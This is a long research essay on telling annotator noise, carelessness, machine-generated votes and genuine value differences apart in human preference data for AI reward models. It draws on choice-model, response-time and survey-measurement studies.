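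For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. They showed each person the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is encouraging, but agreeing with your old statement is easier than writing the same one again. When participants could edit their descriptions, 47% did, although the edits were usually small.

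The returning participants also talked with four models at a time, then rated and ranked the conversations. Their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked in 69% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They made the two judgments only minutes apart, so few can have changed their minds. Some of the inconsistency may come from indifference, since the two most popular models were hard to tell apart, and some from the difference between rating and ranking.

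The researchers use this self-consistency as a ceiling for language models that predict people's rankings. A model could in principle exceed it by predicting what someone usually prefers, as the necklace example shows, but the ceiling is still a useful benchmark. The simulated users were far below it, picking the participant's favourite in 40% of trials when given the real conversations.

None of these studies shows how often people would choose the same AI answer if they saw the same pair again.

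### Memory, learning and changes of mind

Even a planned repeat is hard to interpret if annotators remember their first vote. Suppose that, in the population with a shared leaning, everyone remembers and repeats their first vote 30% of the time. Self-agreement rises from 58% to 71%, and the covariance rises from 0 to 0.063. That covariance is higher than in the population with unequal noise, even though the annotators here do not differ from one another.

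To reduce this effect, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between the two showings, and preferably separate sessions. They suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate an annotator's consistency reliably. That seems too few for decisions about individuals. If an annotator agrees with herself on 80% of 20 repeats, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so her true rate could easily be 65% or 95%. With 100 repeats, the standard error would be 4 points. In their own costing example, five annotators judge 2,000 items each and repeat 5% of them, which gives 100 repeats per person and adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

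*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes a consistency check that doesn't require annotators to judge the same pair twice. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. An annotator who chooses at random will break this rule on a quarter of sets of three items. One who chooses A over B and B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time, will break it on about 11%.

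A single triple therefore reveals little, but many triples can show whether an annotator's votes have a consistent order. Some stable preferences could still look like noise in this check. An annotator might consistently prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone.

Annotators can also learn between the two votes. One person interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* said an annotator's understanding of the concept changes while coding. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies this by having people label the same texts for attempts at social influence before and after their main annotation work. A change between the two rounds could come from practice or noise. Two rounds close together at the start would show how much each person's labels vary before much practice.

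*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) illustrates how hard it can be to recognise learning. Annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later scored some of the texts again. These two annotators' first scores had correlated weakly with each other, but their second scores had a correlation of 0.68. Each annotator's second scores agreed more closely with the other's than with his or her own first scores.

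The two annotators may have learned to apply the scale in the same way. But the researchers chose many of the texts because the annotators had disagreed about them. This selects texts on which at least one first score was unusually far off, so the first scores would predict either annotator's second scores poorly even if neither had learned anything. Having annotators rescore a random selection of texts avoids this problem.

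If people's probabilities of choosing A stay the same between the two rounds, about as many should switch from A to B as from B to A. If 100 people switch to B and only 40 switch to A, something such as practice, new instructions or a change in public opinion has shifted people toward B.

Individual changes of mind can still cancel out, for example if one annotator comes to prefer shorter answers over the summer while another comes to prefer longer ones. To detect this, a developer could ask for votes in January, February and August. Once people have forgotten their earlier votes, momentary noise should lower self-agreement by the same amount over one month as over seven. If January's votes match February's much better than August's, some people have probably changed their minds.

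## Can carelessness be measured by something other than the preference itself?

Repeated votes show how consistent an annotator is, but they can't distinguish someone who doesn't read the answers from someone who reads them and has no preference, since both can agree with themselves half the time. Telling them apart requires evidence other than the annotator's preferences. Hess and Rose, who argue that choices alone can't identify random differences in scale, encourage analysts to add such evidence to their models. A developer could give annotators some tasks with a known answer, record how long annotators take, or collect several signs of how engaged they are.

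### Tasks with a known answer

Suppose a developer takes a good answer about necklaces and makes a second version with the sentences in random order. Hardly anyone could prefer the scrambled version, so a vote for it is almost certainly an error. A few pairs like this, mixed in with the ordinary ones, can measure the lapse rate. If ε now stands for the lapse rate instead of the random error, an annotator's probability of choosing the better answer is

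P = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−λβ·d))

When she lapses, she still picks the better answer half the time by luck, which gives the first term. The rest of the time she follows the two-option logit. If ε = 0.2, her accuracy can't rise above 0.1 + 0.8 = 90%, however much better one answer is. A low λ makes accuracy rise more slowly but doesn't cap it:

| Difference in value (β·d) | λ = 1, no lapses | λ = 1, lapses on 20% of pairs | λ = 0.7, no lapses |
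|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 59% |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 90% | 99.6% |

On pairs of ordinary difficulty, the annotators in the last two columns are almost indistinguishable. On the easiest pairs, one makes an error 10% of the time and the other 0.4%. Over 20 such pairs, the first has an 88% chance of making at least one error, and the second 7%.

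A minority with the opposite taste could also produce such a cap in ordinary votes, but when an item has a known answer, the developer knows the sign of β·d in advance.

Twenty checks don't measure one person's lapse rate well. If an annotator lapses on a fifth of pairs (ε = 0.2), the standard error is 0.13, so she could easily look perfect or twice as careless as she is. The same checks given to 100 people would estimate the average lapse rate to within about 0.03.

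The pattern of errors across annotators also helps to separate occasional lapses by everyone from constant guessing by a few. If everyone guesses on 20% of pairs, about 35% of annotators will make no errors in ten checks, and 1% will make four or more. If instead 20% of annotators guess on every pair and the rest never guess, 80% will make no errors and 17% will make four or more. The overall error rate is 10% in both cases.

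These calculations assume that people guess at random when they lapse. Showing the answers in random positions will expose an annotator who always picks the answer on the right, but not an annotator who always picks the longer answer. To catch the second annotator, a developer needs some checks in which the longer answer is plainly worse, such as a correct reply next to a rambling reply to a different question.

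Known-answer tasks are less informative about λ, because an annotator's λ on one task needn't carry over to another. A developer could make the tasks harder, for example by asking which of two answers contains more spelling mistakes, and see how accuracy falls as the difference shrinks. Taste would have little effect on the result, but someone who counts spelling mistakes precisely may still be erratic when weighing warmth against brevity.

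### Why people fail dominance tests

Choice experiments have long checked for carelessness with a dominance test, in which one option is at least as good as the other on every feature and better on at least one. For example, one pizza might be both cheaper and fresher than the other.

*Fitting garbage class mixed logit models in Stata* (Jonker, 2024) puts the usual share of low-quality respondents in commercial survey samples at 10% to 25%. If those respondents guess, half of them will pass a two-option test by luck, so 5% to 12.5% of the sample will fail even if everyone else passes.

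Careful people sometimes fail a test too. Suppose 15% of a sample guess, and the other 85% have λ = 1 and see a difference in value of 3 between the options. Guessers who fail make up 7.5% of the sample and careful people who fail make up 4%, so about a third of those who fail were careful. Excluding only people who fail two tests would keep nearly all of the careful people, but it would also keep three quarters of the guessers.

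A person may also have a reason for choosing the dominated option. She might suspect that an unusually cheap pizza is bad, or that a slower medical test is more thorough. The researcher assumed that everyone likes low prices and quick results, so the dominance test measures agreement with that assumption as well as attention.

This objection is stronger for AI answers, because in natural pairs one answer is rarely better in every respect. An annotator may prefer a factually wrong answer because she doesn't know the fact, or because the correct one is condescending. Attention checks that state the required response, such as "select the left answer for this item", don't depend on knowledge or taste. But passing one shows only that she read one sentence. She may still skip the last 200 words of the next answer, and people who do this work every day learn to spot the checks.

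Researchers can also measure attention without using the choices. Sandorf (2018), in *Did You Miss Something?*, classified people as inattentive if they hadn't watched a survey's information videos to the end. These people were more likely to have a low scale. They were also more sensitive to cost, so noise wasn't the only difference.

This complicates the rule that different ratios of weights mean different tastes. Someone who hasn't learned what the other features mean may fall back on price, and her choices will then look like those of a person who cares about little else. A test would correctly detect that the direction of her weights is different, but she might weigh the features as others do if she had watched the video. Similarly, an annotator who judges answers by their length because she hasn't read them might share the other annotators' preferences if she did.

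It can therefore be useful to keep people who fail the checks and study them separately. In a choice experiment, House et al. keep respondents whom their filters mark as probably fraudulent or inattentive, examine what those people seem to prefer, and compare results with and without them.

### Garbage classes

Jonker's own method doesn't need any special tasks. *The Garbage Class Mixed Logit Model* (2022) adds a class to the mixed logit for people whose choices have nothing to do with the features. The model multiplies the value of every option by φ, which is 1 for an ordinary respondent and 0 for a respondent in this garbage class. Setting φ to 0 is the same as setting λ to 0, so the model predicts that garbage respondents always choose at random. It then estimates each person's probability of belonging to the garbage class.

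In Jonker's example, 750 people from a commercial panel each made 13 choices between two diagnostic tests for antibiotics. The tests differed in speed, convenience and how much confidence one could have in the result. These are the estimates with and without a garbage class:

| | Ordinary mixed logit | With a garbage class |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on speed | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Average weight on convenience | 1.8 | 5.1 |
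| Average weight on confidence | 3.6 | 10.5 |
| Correlation of speed and convenience weights | 0.23 | −0.68 |
| Correlation of speed and confidence weights | 0.43 | −0.27 |
| Share in the garbage class | – | 34% |

Adding the garbage class nearly triples the average weights, but confidence is still worth about three times as much as speed. The implied spread of tastes changes more than this ratio does. The normal distributions in the ordinary model imply that 14% of people would prefer a slower test, which is hard to believe. The garbage class reduces this to 3%.

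The correlations also change sign. Jonker finds the negative ones more sensible, since they describe people who want either speed or the other two qualities. A group of people who put no weight on any feature can produce positive correlations by itself, because everyone else has larger weights on all three.

The size of the garbage class depends partly on what the analyst assumes beforehand. The 34% comes from giving everyone a 50% chance of being in it. When Jonker lowered that to 20%, closer to the usual estimates for commercial samples, the class shrank to 28% and the average weight on confidence fell from 10.5 to 7.8. The assumption matters because thirteen choices don't always show whether someone belongs in the class. If a person's choices are equally likely under both explanations, her probability of being in it stays at the 50% or 20% the analyst started with.

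Jonker also reanalysed four choice experiments and found that the model has the same effect as screening people by hand with the root likelihood test, which measures how well a model predicts each person's choices. The agreement is reassuring about the calculation, but both methods use the same choices, so neither provides outside evidence that the people it removes were careless.

A respondent who read every question but didn't mind which test she got would also have weights near zero, so Jonker's estimate includes people with no preference as well as those who clicked at random. In preference data on AI answers, the class could also include people with strong tastes for something the developer didn't measure, such as humour. But the model would miss someone who always picks the longer answer, because length is a recorded feature and her choices follow it perfectly.

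Jonker's software also requires each person to have made at least as many choices as there are varying weights. That is easy with three features, but with the thousands of internal features in a reward model, every annotator would have to make thousands of choices.

### What a quick choice means

Most people take longer to choose between options they like about equally. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this pattern in *Time Will Tell* to learn about preferences from noisy choices. People are also slower to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, so the pattern isn't limited to matters of taste.

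Psychologists often explain it with an evidence-accumulation model. In the simplest one, the drift-diffusion model, a person comparing answers A and B receives a stream of noisy impressions, each favouring one or the other. She keeps a running total and stops as soon as it reaches a boundary, set at b in favour of either answer. The total drifts towards the answer she values more, at a speed v equal to the difference in value. When v is large, the total reaches a boundary quickly, usually the one for the answer she values more, but when v is zero it wanders with no drift towards either.

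Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model when we ignore the time taken:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

In the earlier notation, v is β·d and 2b is λ. The average time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If b = 1, an annotator chooses as follows:

| Difference in value (v) | Chooses A | Average time |
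|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 0.25 |

Decision time can therefore distinguish two annotators whose choices are identical. The annotator who picks A 73% of the time could have a weight of 1 and a scale of 1, or a weight of 2 and a scale of 0.5. In the second case, she cares twice as much and needs half as much evidence, so on average she decides four times as fast.

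This works only if the impressions are equally noisy for everyone. If an annotator's impressions were twice as noisy, her preference twice as strong, and the total she waits for twice as large, her choices and response times would be exactly the same. Given the model, response times can separate strength of preference from haste, but not from how clearly she takes in what she reads, so λ and β are still confounded at the level of her impressions.

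### What response times can prove

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a larger momentary difference in value between two options, in either direction, leads to a faster choice. The noise around a person's underlying preference can have any distribution.

Under such weak assumptions, the option an annotator picks most often may not be the one she values more on average. Suppose she values A above B by 1 on 70% of occasions, and B above A by 4 on the other 30%. She picks A most of the time, but on average she values B more by 0.5. Her response times reveal this, because she decides quickly whenever she picks B.

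The researchers prove that A is at least as good as B for her, whatever the noise looks like, if the following holds at every time t:

F_B(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_A(t)

Here p, which must be above one half, is the share of occasions on which she picks A. F_A(t) is the share of her A choices made within time t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p turns the condition into a running count of her votes on the pair, sorted from fastest to slowest. If A is never behind in that count, she prefers A. In the example, B leads at the start, so the test doesn't show that she prefers A.

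If the noise is symmetric, response times can also be used to predict her preferences between pairs she hasn't compared. Say she picks C over A 80% of the time and C over B 60% of the time. The researchers show that the times to compare are those at the (1 − p)/p percentile, where p is how often she picks C, rather than the averages or medians. That is the 25th percentile of her times when she picks C over A and the 67th when she picks C over B. The answer with the longer time at its percentile is closer to C in value, and is therefore the better of the two.

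They also prove that every model with symmetric noise of this kind, including logit, satisfies the first condition, and that drift-diffusion models do too. An analyst who believes in logit therefore loses nothing by using the theorem. But the theorem concerns which answer an annotator prefers and doesn't measure λ. It also requires a full distribution of response times for each pair. A developer with one vote per annotator doesn't have that unless votes from different people can stand in for repeated votes from the same person.

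### Response times in reward learning

Recent work on reward models makes stronger assumptions to use fewer votes. Echenique and colleagues consider anonymous annotators who each vote once. They prove that response times make it possible to recover the average preference, which the votes alone can't reveal, if the drift-diffusion model is right and every annotator has the same boundary b.

Their estimator gives each vote a weight that depends on how long it took, then averages the weighted votes. With b = 1, their formula gives a weight of 3.0 to a vote cast after 0.25 units of time, 1.0 after 0.5 units, 0.16 after 1 unit, and nearly zero after 2 units. On simulated data and a set of real choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, the method did about as well as it would have with a known boundary, while an estimate from choices alone stayed biased however much data it had.

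The assumption of a common boundary matters a great deal here because the boundary is λ. The researchers say it amounts to assuming the same noise level for everyone in the Bradley–Terry model, and they discuss adjustments in an appendix. If one annotator with a weak preference decides on half as much evidence as everyone else, the estimator will count that preference at about three times its strength, whereas pooled votes would count it at about half.

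Careless voters could do more damage. Suppose 5% of votes come from people who click on the longer answer after 0.25 units of time without reading either one, and everyone else prefers brevity enough to pick the shorter answer 58% of the time. Once votes are weighted, the careless 5% are enough to cancel that preference. In a simple count, the shorter answer would still win with 55%. The method also estimates b mainly from the fastest responses, where careless clicks are likely to be.

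*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* reaches a similar result for a model that must adapt to a new type of person from a few examples. The model can't always do this from votes alone, but it can if it also has response times. In the drift-diffusion model, the average vote (+1 for A and −1 for B) divided by the average time is v/b, so the curve that makes strong preferences hard to measure cancels out. The paper sets the boundary b at one half for everyone, which fixes λ at 1.

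*ResponseRank* is more cautious. It compares response times only within a group of similar votes, such as those of one annotator, and uses only their order. If an annotator took 4 seconds on one pair and 9 on another, training pushes the reward model to give the first pair the larger difference in scores, regardless of how quickly other annotators work. In simulations with annotators of different speeds, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data, while shuffled times gave no such benefit. However, those times were simulated, and the paper's experiments with language used agreement between annotators, rather than response time, as the sign of a strong preference.

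The method also can't show whether one annotator cares more than another, only which of each annotator's preferences are strongest.

### Reading takes time

In an experiment with two sums of money, people spend nearly all of the response time deciding. The two necklace answers total 409 words, which take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A colleague who reads 20% faster saves 17 seconds, which could easily be larger than any effect of preference strength. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to allow for such extra time, but reading time varies with the pair of answers as well as the person.

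A quick vote on the necklace pair is also ambiguous. An annotator who votes after 6 seconds can't have read both answers. She may be clicking through the batch, or she may dislike long answers so much that one look at 356 words was enough. In the second case, her vote is as informative as any of her others. Slow votes are no easier to interpret, since she may have been thinking hard or doing something else.

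Survey researchers usually take speed as a bad sign. In *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2022) use response times to identify careless answers to questionnaires, noting that most earlier methods can detect only particular patterns of carelessness. A fast click might therefore raise a vote's weight in a reward-learning method but mark the vote for removal in a survey-cleaning method.

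The two readings of a fast response are compatible if one applies within a person and the other between people. In the drift-diffusion model, an annotator responds faster than usual on pairs where her preference is strong, while an annotator with a low boundary responds faster and less consistently than other people on all pairs. With a drift rate of v = 1, halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 lowers an annotator's accuracy from 88% to 73% and makes her more than three times as fast.

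A developer can look for people who fit neither pattern by checking whether their times depend on the length of the answers. Anyone who reads the answers should take longer when there are more words. If somebody spends 8 seconds on every pair, whether it contains 50 words or 500, she probably isn't reading them. Showing the answers one at a time before the voting buttons appear would partly separate reading time from decision time, though people may make up their minds halfway through the first answer.

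### Engagement as a hidden cause

Any single sign of carelessness is unreliable, so an analyst might combine several. In *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, Hess and Stathopoulos (2013) argue against letting λ depend directly on response time or on how well people say they understood the task. Both are imperfect measures of engagement, and an unrecorded factor may affect both these measures and the choices.

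They treat engagement, α, as a hidden variable that affects the choices and the other measurements alike. Each person's α is partly predictable from characteristics such as age and partly random. In the choice model, it sets the scale:

λ = exp(τα)

If τ were 0.3, a person one standard deviation above average in engagement would have a λ of 1.35, and a person one standard deviation below would have a λ of 0.74. In separate equations, the same α helps predict how long each person took and how strongly they agreed with statements about the survey.

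On its own, the equation for λ would be another random-scale model, open to Hess and Rose's objection. The extra equations change this because they contain α but no taste weights, so the variation in λ has to match people's behaviour outside the choices as well as the choices themselves.

Hess and Stathopoulos applied the model to 368 British rail and bus commuters, who each made ten choices between their usual journey and two alternatives. The journeys differed in features such as fare, travel time, crowding and delays. Afterwards, the commuters rated four statements, such as that the scenarios were realistic and that they had fully understood the tasks. The survey also recorded how long each person took.

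People who agreed more with the statements tended to take longer and choose more consistently, as one would expect if engagement influenced all three. University graduates and people aged 35 to 50 scored higher on engagement. To avoid creating an artificial advantage, the researchers used lognormal distributions for both scale and tastes and let tastes correlate freely.

Scale accounted for only 7% to 8% of the differences in people's weights, far less than if most apparent differences in taste were differences in noise. Hess and Stathopoulos acknowledge that this figure may be too low, because the model attributes to taste any difference in scale that is unrelated to the five measurements. They also had only each person's total time for the survey, so someone could have rushed the choices and spent longer on other parts.

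The estimate could also be too high for a different reason. A commuter who spends three hours a day on trains may find the scenarios realistic, take her time over them, and care more than others about every feature. The model would assign her a high λ, indicating engagement, when she actually differs in how much the subject matters to her. One of the statements, "When evaluating a public transport service, I take into account all service characteristics", describes how she weighs the features at least as much as how carefully she answered.

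For annotators, a developer could replace some of these self-reports with known-answer tasks. Scores on these tasks depend little on taste, so they give a better reason to interpret α as carefulness. Another possible measure is how much a person's time rises with the number of words. The model would still attribute strength of preference to scale if people who care more about AI answers also try harder on the known-answer tasks, which seems likely to some extent.

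### Answers written by machines

All of these measurements depend on a person giving the answers. An annotator can now paste each pair into a language model and copy its choice, or let a program do the whole job. Sean Westwood showed in a 2025 *PNAS* paper that an automated survey respondent can pass attention checks.

Such a program could do well on every measure discussed here. It would choose the sensible answer over the scrambled one, so its estimated lapse rate would be close to zero. It could wait 100 seconds before voting on 409 words and 25 seconds before voting on 100, and it could agree that the tasks were clear and realistic. Its votes would follow the features of the answers closely enough to keep it out of the garbage class, and if it were stable, it would repeat them when shown the same pair again. A model of engagement would give it one of the highest values of λ in the sample,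 although none of its votes would reflect a human preference.

Weighting votes by reliability would then make matters worse. Suppose 80 people vote on a pair and 60% of them prefer the shorter answer, while 20 automated respondents all choose the longer one. The shorter answer loses with 48% of the votes. If the developer doubles the weight of the 20 because they look careful, the shorter answer's share falls to 40%. The reward model would learn another model's bias toward longer answers, and the developer would believe that the bias came from people.

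Annotators who use a model only some of the time are harder to classify. An annotator who asks for a summary of the long answer and then judges for herself still expresses a preference, though about a text she hasn't fully read. If another copies the model's verdict whenever a pair looks tedious, the labels mix the annotator's preference weights with the model's, and a developer might mistake the mixture for a change of mind.

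Unusually high agreement between respondents can suggest that they run on the same model. Two people drawn at random from a population that splits 60–40 on a pair will agree 52% of the time, while respondents that run on the same model will agree almost always, even on pairs that divide everyone else. But a program can spread the votes out by giving each respondent a different persona. People who share an unusual taste will also agree with each other where the majority splits, so a developer who removes suspicious clusters may remove a minority with them. Supervised sessions with people whose identity the developer has confirmed would address the problem more directly, but they cost more and would probably reach fewer kinds of people.

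## When is a stable disagreement a difference in values?

Suppose a developer has confirmed that two annotators are real people who read the answers, and has shown them the necklace pair and dozens like it more than once. She nearly always picks the longer answer, and he nearly always picks the shorter one. Neither momentary noise nor a difference in λ can explain that. But the two may still want the same things from an AI:

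| Explanation | Why he might pick the short answer | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the criterion | He takes "helpful" to mean easy to act on, while she takes it to mean informative | Reword the question |
| Guidelines | He applies a rule against padding, which she thinks doesn't cover this case | Clarify the rule |
| Factual belief | He believes that most people stop reading after 100 words | Supply the evidence |
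| Imagined user | He pictures a shopper in a hurry, while she pictures someone who enjoys comparing options | Describe the user |
| Values | He would want the short answer even if they agreed on everything above | Decide whose preference the model should serve |

Any of the five can change the ratios or signs of the weights an analyst estimates, so the Swait–Louviere test could detect a difference in each case without showing which one caused it. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Mumpower and Stewart, who found that qualified people differ in how they define a problem and interpret the evidence as well as in their values.

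Developers often allow these differences on purpose. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many annotation protocols don't specify what makes one answer better, especially when the annotators are experts. Developers expect the reward model to infer the criteria from the votes. If the experts interpreted the question differently, the model will learn a mixture of their interpretations.

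### When one question measures different things

Psychologists who design tests say that a question has measurement invariance if it works in the same way for everyone. For a vote on two answers, this means that people with the same preference have the same chance of voting for A, whichever group they belong to:

P(vote for A | preference, group) = P(vote for A | preference)

A question that breaks this rule has differential item functioning, or DIF. The term comes from educational testing, where a question has DIF if equally able students have different chances of answering it correctly.

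Suppose a user tells an AI that he has just failed his driving test for the third time. Answer A lists common faults and ways to practise, while answer B offers sympathy and encouragement. Two groups of annotators answer four questions about the pair, and these are the shares who pick A:

| Question | Group that reads "helpful" as informative | Group that reads "helpful" as supportive |
|---|---|---|
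| Which answer is more helpful? | 90% | 10% |
| Which gives more practical advice? | 95% | 95% |
| Which is more comforting? | 5% | 5% |
| Which should the AI give this user? | 70% | 70% |

A developer who asked only the first question would conclude that the groups have opposite preferences. The other answers show that the groups perceive the texts the same way and, on the whole, want the same one. The first question therefore has differential item functioning (DIF). If the groups differed in values, they would also disagree on the fourth question.

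Repeating the first question wouldn't expose the problem. People in both groups would give the same answer twice 82% of the time, because each person interprets "helpful" the same way in both votes. Swapping the order of the answers or rewording the user's message wouldn't help either. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend other methods for this case, such as comparing how groups respond to several related questions or asking annotators in interviews what they think a criterion means.

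Comparing questions works only if some of them are free of DIF. If every question in a dataset uses the word "helpful", the two groups will appear to have opposite preferences on all of them. Researchers sometimes rely on questions that experts consider free of DIF, but King, Murray and colleagues (2004) point out in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* that this does not explain how the experts know. Even the fourth question in the table depends on what people understand by "should".

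### Inferring causes from the answers

Zhang and colleagues, who classified the necklace pair under verbosity, tried to explain disagreements by reading the answers people disagreed about. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

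The researchers developed ten categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair can belong to several categories, so the shares don't add up to 100%:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt with more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
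| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or invented facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" and not from annotators' errors. The taxonomy usefully lists what people might disagree about, but I don't think it can support that conclusion. Four annotators who all lean towards the same answer, and each vote for it 88% of the time, would split on 40% of pairs. Many of those pairs would contain one long answer and one short one, and a researcher looking for a cause would attribute the splits to verbosity. To show that length matters, the researchers would also need to know how often the two answers differ in length when annotators agree.

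The categories also describe the answers, not the reasons for a vote. Any row of the first table could lead someone to choose the shorter necklace answer. Complexity may divide people because they imagine users with different levels of knowledge, and a refusal may divide them because they interpret the safety guidelines differently. Even the researchers agreed only moderately on the full set of causes when three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

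The same work also reports that in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. This is harder to explain by noise on close decisions, because strong votes in both directions should be rare if people shared one set of preferences and split only when the answers were close.

In the standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained, a small gap between the two answers' scores did not help to identify such pairs. Ranking pairs by this gap placed a strongly contested pair above one that wasn't 44% to 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that predicts both an average reward and a spread for each answer reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2.

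Contested pairs therefore seem to have recognisable features. However, the first result is weaker evidence against the noise explanation than it looks, because the comparison includes pairs that annotators agreed were ties, and their scores should also be close. The predicted spread also can't show why people disagree, because an ambiguous prompt could produce the same spread as a conflict of values.

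### When both answers are acceptable

Two people can also prefer different answers while finding both acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. An annotator forced to choose might pick either date, depending on which event she has in mind, and still accept the other.

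The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged each prompt, marking each of its three answers as acceptable or not and giving a short reason. In 225 of the 321 pairings of a person with a prompt, the person accepted more than one answer. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were each accepted by two or more judges. A developer who kept only the most accepted answer to each of these prompts would discard at least one other answer that most of the judges accepted.

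Two or more answers had majority support on 79% of prompts, but this is weak evidence of several shared points of view because it mostly follows from how often participants said yes. They accepted 65% of the answers overall, and if they had accepted each one independently with that probability, the figure would still have been about 80%. The written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three judges accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

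Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner per prompt distorts how popular the answers seem. The answer in position A won on 57 prompts and the answer in position B won on 36, although participants accepted B's answers slightly more often. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so A's lead may come largely from how the researchers broke ties.

Asking whether each answer is acceptable still adds little work to a preference vote. If our two annotators each accept both necklace answers, their disagreement is real but matters little. If each rejects the other's choice, the developer has more reason to find out why.

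### Tests that separate the explanations

A developer can begin by defining the criterion. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on which necklace answer is more helpful. The developer defines "helpful" as giving the user more to consider and asks the same annotators again. If the split becomes 90–10, most of the disagreement came from how they interpreted the word. The developer should describe the user in a separate step, since otherwise they won't know which change mattered. Quoting the relevant guideline next to the pair tests the second explanation in the same way.

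However, a very narrow criterion can hide a difference in values. Nearly everyone will agree on which answer is shorter, even if they disagree about whether shorter is better. After setting the criterion, the developer should also ask people which answer they would want the model to give.

Giving an annotator a missing fact tests whether her preference depends on a belief. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared which plans people preferred for solving maths and trivia questions with how well those plans worked. The preferences didn't accurately predict which plans helped users, whether help meant accuracy, speed or a combination of the two. An annotator who learns that the plan she rejected works better may change her vote. If she doesn't, she may value something else about her first choice or may not believe the claim, so the developer should ask her which. Giving other annotators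 an irrelevant fact would show how many people change their votes merely because they were prompted to reconsider.

Asking for reasons can reveal explanations that the developer hadn't considered, but it can also change the judgment. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a design in which annotators rate how harmful ambiguous social media posts are, explain each rating in at least 50 words, and say how relevant their identity or experience felt. One group describes its background before rating the posts, while a control group does so only afterwards, so that talk of identity can't influence its ratings. Both groups write reasons, so the comparison doesn't show how writing them affects the ratings. The posts are also unusually hard cases, chosen because people's backgrounds are likely to affect how they read them.

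Anchoring vignettes help when people use the same rating scale differently. King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in government, then asked them to rate several fictional people on the same scale. One of them, Moses, lacks clean water, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares and "suffers in silence". Everyone reads the same description of Moses, so differences in how people rate him should come from how they use the scale.

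In surveys of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a fictional person in one of the survey's vignettes. When the researchers replaced each person's self-rating with its rank among that person's ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

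A developer could do the same by having annotators rate three fixed answers of low, medium and high quality. Suppose one annotator rates the long necklace answer 4 out of 5 and another rates it 2. The first rates the fixed answers 2, 4 and 5, and the second rates them 1, 2 and 4. Both rate the necklace answer the same as the medium one, so they differ only in how generously they rate.

The method assumes that people apply the same standards to the vignettes as to the item being rated, and that they all understand the vignettes in the same way. The second assumption fails if one annotator judges the fixed answers by how informative they are and another by how supportive they are, and the two may then rank those answers differently. King and colleagues treat inconsistent rankings as ties, but a developer should look at them, because they can show that people read the criterion differently.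 A vignette that states what the user needs ("Ana wants facts and no sympathy") leaves less room for the annotator's own values to affect the ranking.

### Predicting new choices

A person's values should also predict choices she hasn't made yet. Ghafouri and colleagues list this among the signs of a genuine preference, along with consistency over time, consistency across wordings, and agreement with the person's related attitudes. A developer could ask annotators whether they prefer brief or detailed answers, then predict which answer they will choose on new pairs that force a trade-off between brevity and detail.

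The direction of each annotator's choices matters because noise makes predictions from their stated preferences less accurate but doesn't reverse them. Suppose half the annotators say they want brevity and half say they want detail, and each person chooses accordingly on 70% of new pairs. Predictions based on their statements would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for always predicting the short answer. If people still follow their statements after the developer has fixed the criterion and described the user, a difference in values becomes a much better explanation.

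There is little evidence that stated values pass such a test. PRISM participants' stated values were only weakly related to their reasons for choosing a favourite model. Their statements were stable two years later, but that doesn't show that the statements predict votes.

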